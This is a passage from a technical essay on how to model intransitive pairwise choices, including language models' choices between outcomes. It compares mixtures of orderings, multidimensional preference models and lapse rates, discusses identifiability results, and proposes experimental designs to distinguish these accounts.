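Something other than a mixture must therefore cause the violations in these eight cases, and perhaps contributes to those in other cases. Unequal variances are one possible cause, although the mixture could have approximated large differences in variance by adding components. The test's null model is also only approximate, so some rejections may be false positives.

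A preference for certain letters could also cause violations of transitivity in the way described earlier, because the algorithm that Chawla and colleagues list keeps the same two random letters for each pair of outcomes through every wording and both orders. A handful of orderings can't reproduce shifts that differ from pair to pair, so adding a component to the mixture would do little to improve the fit.

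### Several dimensions

In 2005 David Causeur and François Husson extended the Bradley-Terry model by placing each item on a plane instead of a line. An item can then do well against one rival and badly against another of similar overall strength. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) proposes another multidimensional model and reports that it predicts real data sets better than an earlier one.

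The general preference model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), is a recent version for judgments about text. In its simplest form, each outcome has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the log-odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ are

$$L(x,y)=b(x)\,a(y)-a(x)\,b(y).$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ reverses the sign, as it must for log-odds. A formula with this property is antisymmetric. A three-outcome cycle takes only a few lines:

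| Outcome | $a$ | $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | $-0.5$ | $-0.87$ |
| Kayak | $-0.5$ | $0.87$ |
| \$10 | $1$ | $0$ |

- Horse over kayak: $(-0.87)(-0.5)-(-0.5)(0.87)=0.87$
- Kayak over \$10: $(0.87)(1)-(-0.5)(0)=0.87$
- \$10 over horse: $(0)(-0.5)-(1)(-0.87)=0.87$

The three outcomes are points on a circle of radius 1, a third of a turn apart, and the log-odds that one beats another equal the sine of the angle between them. Each outcome therefore beats the next around the circle with a probability of 0.70. If the points were at 0, 80 and 160 degrees instead, the probabilities would be 0.73 for each neighbouring pair and 0.58 for the outer pair. That gives a clear order, but it violates moderate transitivity.

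No mixture of orderings can produce the cycle in the table, because the three probabilities around a cycle can add up to at most 2 in a mixture, and here they add up to 2.11. A reliably measured cycle this strong would favour a multidimensional model over a mixture. Mixtures must also satisfy limits that involve more outcomes. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) derives such limits for related kinds of ordering but finds complete rankings too hard to solve, so an analyst can't rely on having a full list of them.

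Two dimensions are too few for some simple patterns. Suppose a house beats the horse, the kayak and the \$10. Any point on the circle beats only points in the half-turn behind it, and these three points don't fit into a half-turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that a cycle and an outcome that beats all of it need at least four dimensions, and that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycles can't have such an outcome. Its hybrid model solves this by adding an ordinary Bradley-Terry score. If the house has a score of 3 and the others have 0, the house beats each of them at least 88% of the time, because the cyclic term can lower its log-odds by at most 1.

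*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that the model can reproduce any table of log-odds for $N$ outcomes if it has $2N$ dimensions. A close fit with that many dimensions is therefore no evidence for the model, so the analyst has to choose the number of dimensions by how well the model predicts held-out pairs.

Both papers apply these models to judgments about which of two replies to a prompt is better. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of such judgments, the hybrid improved on both the Bradley-Terry and general preference models, by 1.23% for one small language model. We can't infer from those results how many dimensions a language model's own choices between outcomes have. Chawla and colleagues study such choices and mention multidimensional comparison as a possible cause of intransitivity, but they fit only the mixture. A direct test would be to fit the mixture and a multidimensional model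 to the same choice matrix and score them on the same held-out pairs.

### Two opposite orderings or many coin flips?

Suppose a language model follows one ordering in a random 60% of its answers and the exact reverse in the other 40%. In every pair, the outcome that ranks higher in the first ordering wins 60% of the time. Now suppose the model has only the first ordering but decides a random 80% of its answers by coin flip. The higher outcome wins in the other 20% and in half of the coin flips, which is again 60%.

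The two accounts also agree when the orderings are noisy. Let $d$ be the score gap between two outcomes in the main ordering. In the reverse ordering the gap is $-d$, and $\Lambda(-d)=1-\Lambda(d)$, so

$$0.6\,\Lambda(d)+0.4\,\Lambda(-d)=0.4+0.2\,\Lambda(d)=\frac{0.8}{2}+(1-0.8)\,\Lambda(d).$$

The right-hand side is the formula for one ordering with a lapse rate of 0.8. In general, an ordering with weight $\pi$ above one half and its reverse with weight $1-\pi$ give the same choice probabilities as a single ordering with a lapse rate of $2(1-\pi)$. Because the two accounts make identical predictions, neither more answers to the same pairs nor held-out pairs can distinguish them. In the example, the effective number of components is 1.96 for the mixture and 1.00 for the single ordering, so which count the analyst reports depends only on the prior.

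The human answers to the moral dilemmas come close to this situation. If the 26% component were the exact reverse of the 59% component, the two would be equivalent to 33% of answers following the main ordering and 52% being coin flips. So the evidence for a group that protects high-status people depends on how its ordering differs from an exact reversal. Those differences can be hard to detect. In the 60/40 example, changing one score gap in the minority ordering by 0.5 changes that pair's choice probability by at most 0.05, so detecting it takes several hundred answers on that pair.

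### What pairs can identify in principle

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when each person makes only one choice between two replies, the choices do not in general reveal what types of people the population contains. Their proof uses a population in which half the people have one set of preferences and the other half have the exact opposite. Every pair of replies then splits the population evenly, whatever the preferences are, so even choices from an unlimited number of people can't reveal whether the two halves disagree about humour, politics or anything else.

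Pairwise choices can identify hidden types, but they don't always do so. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the exact pairwise choice probabilities for five or more outcomes almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry orderings, including its weights. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible parameters, so a randomly chosen mixture has zero probability of being one.

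Mixtures of exactly opposite orderings are among the exceptions. A coin flip is the same as following a flat Bradley-Terry ordering, in which all scores are equal. The 60/40 mixture therefore gives the same choice probabilities as a mixture with 20% weight on the main ordering and 80% on a flat one.

The theorem gives limited support to the estimates in the table. It covers mixtures of two components without lapse rates, whereas the mixture fitted to language models has up to five components, each with a lapse rate. Zhang and colleagues leave larger numbers of components as an open problem. The theorem also assumes the probabilities are known exactly. A mixture near an exception is identifiable in principle, but identifying it may take an impractical number of answers.

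Complete rankings carry much more information about a mixture than pairs do, because all the comparisons in a ranking come from the same component, while separate pairwise answers may come from different ones. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), complete rankings of six or more items almost always identify a mixture in the corresponding model for rankings, as long as the number of components stays within a limit that grows very quickly with the length of the ranking.

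### Are repeated answers only sampling noise?

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, reject the idea of hidden types within a single language model. They asked models to choose between hotel rooms on behalf of a user and estimated the monetary value of each feature. Economists often analyse such choices by humans with a mixed logit model, which lets the value of a feature vary from person to person. Reusens and colleagues instead use a model with one set of values. They argue that repeated answers from one language model with a fixed prompt are independent draws from a single distribution, so the variation is sampling noise rather than stable differences between decision-makers.

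Repeated answers from a language model that answers immediately are independent, because the model has the same choice probabilities each time it receives the same prompt. Its answers cannot be grouped by respondent, whereas answers to surveys of people often can. In the university data that Cattelan analyses, for example, the same student compared many pairs, so that student's answers can be linked.

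But answers that are independent draws from one distribution can still come from a mixture, and a single scale can then fail to match how the choice probabilities for different pairs relate to each other. The hotel study can't test this, because each of its 480 rooms appears in only one of the 240 choices, so no three rooms form a triad. The main experiments also used temperature 0, where repeated answers hardly vary, so the noise term in the fitted model must mostly represent choices that the formula for hotel features gets wrong.

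Chawla and colleagues say only that the choices look as if they came from several orderings, and make no claim about the mechanism. Under this reading, their model is compatible with the view that variation between repeated answers is sampling noise. They go further when they write that users may receive answers from different modes of preference. A whole conversation would follow one ordering only if that ordering persisted from one answer to the next, and separate pairwise answers provide no evidence about whether it does.

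### Designs that separate the accounts

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what extra data would help. They code an answer as $+1$ or $-1$ and define persistent disagreement, $\tau$, as the variance of the average answer across hidden types. They also allow for respondents who have no preference but must choose anyway. If 60% of separate answers favour $x$, $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96, and the share of respondents with no preference anywhere from 0 to 80%.

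Two additions resolve this. An option to abstain reveals how often there is no preference. Two answers from the same respondent reveal the persistent part, because

$$\tau=\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2),$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two answers. Equivalently, $\tau/2$ is the amount by which answers from different respondents disagree more often than answers from the same respondent.

The closest equivalent for a language model is to ask several questions in the same conversation. If the model draws an ordering at the start and keeps it, its answers will be correlated. The questions should concern different pairs, because a model that sees the same question twice may repeat its earlier answer. A choice among three outcomes is another test. The table shows what the two accounts of the 60/40 example predict.

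| Observation | Opposite orderings, 60/40 | One ordering, 80% lapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One choice agrees with the main ordering | 60% | 60% |
| Two choices in one context both agree with it, or both disagree | 100% | 52% |
| Best of three is the top, middle or bottom outcome | 60%, 0%, 40% | 47%, 27%, 27% |

Even if the model followed its drawn ordering in 90% of its answers, the 100% figure would fall only to 82%, so a few dozen contexts would be enough to tell the accounts apart.

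The two pairs should have no outcome in common. If the kayak's utility alone varied from context to context, only comparisons that include the kayak would be correlated. Correlated answers to horse against kayak and book against \$10 would therefore suggest a change in the whole ordering, or at least in several outcomes at once. The main ordering should also favour the first option in half the questions and the second in the rest, so that a tendency to repeat the last letter doesn't look like a stable ordering.

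When each menu has three or more options, one choice per context can be enough to identify the distribution of types. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues that proves this, assuming that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the features vary enough. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly shows that the means and correlations of utilities can be recovered from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise ones.

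The practical gain can be modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. They then trained several language models together so that each could specialise in a type. For the two opposite types, the best-matching models predicted choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy after training on choices between two phrases, and 58.4% for both types after training on choices among three. When training used the true types, the accuracies were 76.0% and 77.3%.

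A useless third option can shift a language model's odds between the other two, as the experiments with financial assets showed. That shift could cause a mismatch between choices from pairs and choices from menus of three, so it is safer to fit each account to some of the three-option menus and predict the rest.

### A language model may agree with its earlier answers

Answers within one context may also be correlated because the language model conditions on its earlier answers and keeps later ones consistent with them. The covariance formula assumes that the two answers are independent once the hidden type is fixed, which may not hold when the first answer is in the context for the second. Reusens and colleagues found an effect of this kind with choices attributed to the user. The models' implied willingness to pay rose when the prompt described earlier bookings in which the user took the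 more expensive room, and fell when the user had taken the cheaper one.

When a language model answers with a single letter, it is very hard to tell whether its answers are correlated because it drew a hidden ordering at the start or because its first answer influenced the next. Only the text carries over from one answer to the next, so a hidden ordering could not persist, and any correlation has to pass through the visible first answer. Replacing that answer with one the analyst wrote doesn't help, because the model receives the same text either way.

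A language model that reasons before it answers can write down an approach, such as protecting the youngest, and then apply it. This allows a cleaner design:

1. Ask the model to describe how it would decide between outcomes of this kind, without comparing any two.
2. Copy the conversation up to that point.
3. Ask about one pair in the first copy and a different pair in the second.
4. Repeat with many newly sampled descriptions, and measure how often the two answers favour the same ordering.

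The two answers share the description but cannot influence each other, so any correlation between them must come from the sampled description. Writing a description may make the model more consistent than usual, so the analyst should check that the pooled choice probabilities match those from ordinary prompts. As a related check, Chawla and colleagues suggest sorting the reasoning texts by topic and seeing whether the topics correspond to the fitted components.

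### Prompts that should select a component

If a language model's neutral answers mix several orderings, an instruction to protect the most vulnerable people should increase the weight of one ordering without changing the scores within any of them. To test this, an analyst can fit the orderings to answers from a neutral prompt, then refit only their weights to answers from the new prompt. With five orderings, this leaves four free parameters, because the weights sum to one. If this restricted fit predicts held-out pairs about as well as a fit with new scores, the orderings describe structure that persists across the two prompts.

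Changing a model's choices with an instruction is not enough to show that it has several orderings or dimensions, because every account predicts that instructions can change choices, including one with a single scale whose scores depend on the prompt. For example, Reusens and colleagues found that describing the user as a business traveller whose company pays for everything raised the implied willingness to pay, and that describing a student on a tight budget lowered it. A language model can also follow an ordering that plays no part in its neutral answers, such as ranking gifts alphabetically when asked to. The test is therefore whether components estimated from neutral answers can predict the new choices in detail.

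In the 60/40 example, a prompt that selects the minority ordering should lower the main ordering's win rate from 60% to near zero in every pair, whereas a change in the lapse rate could not lower it below 50%.
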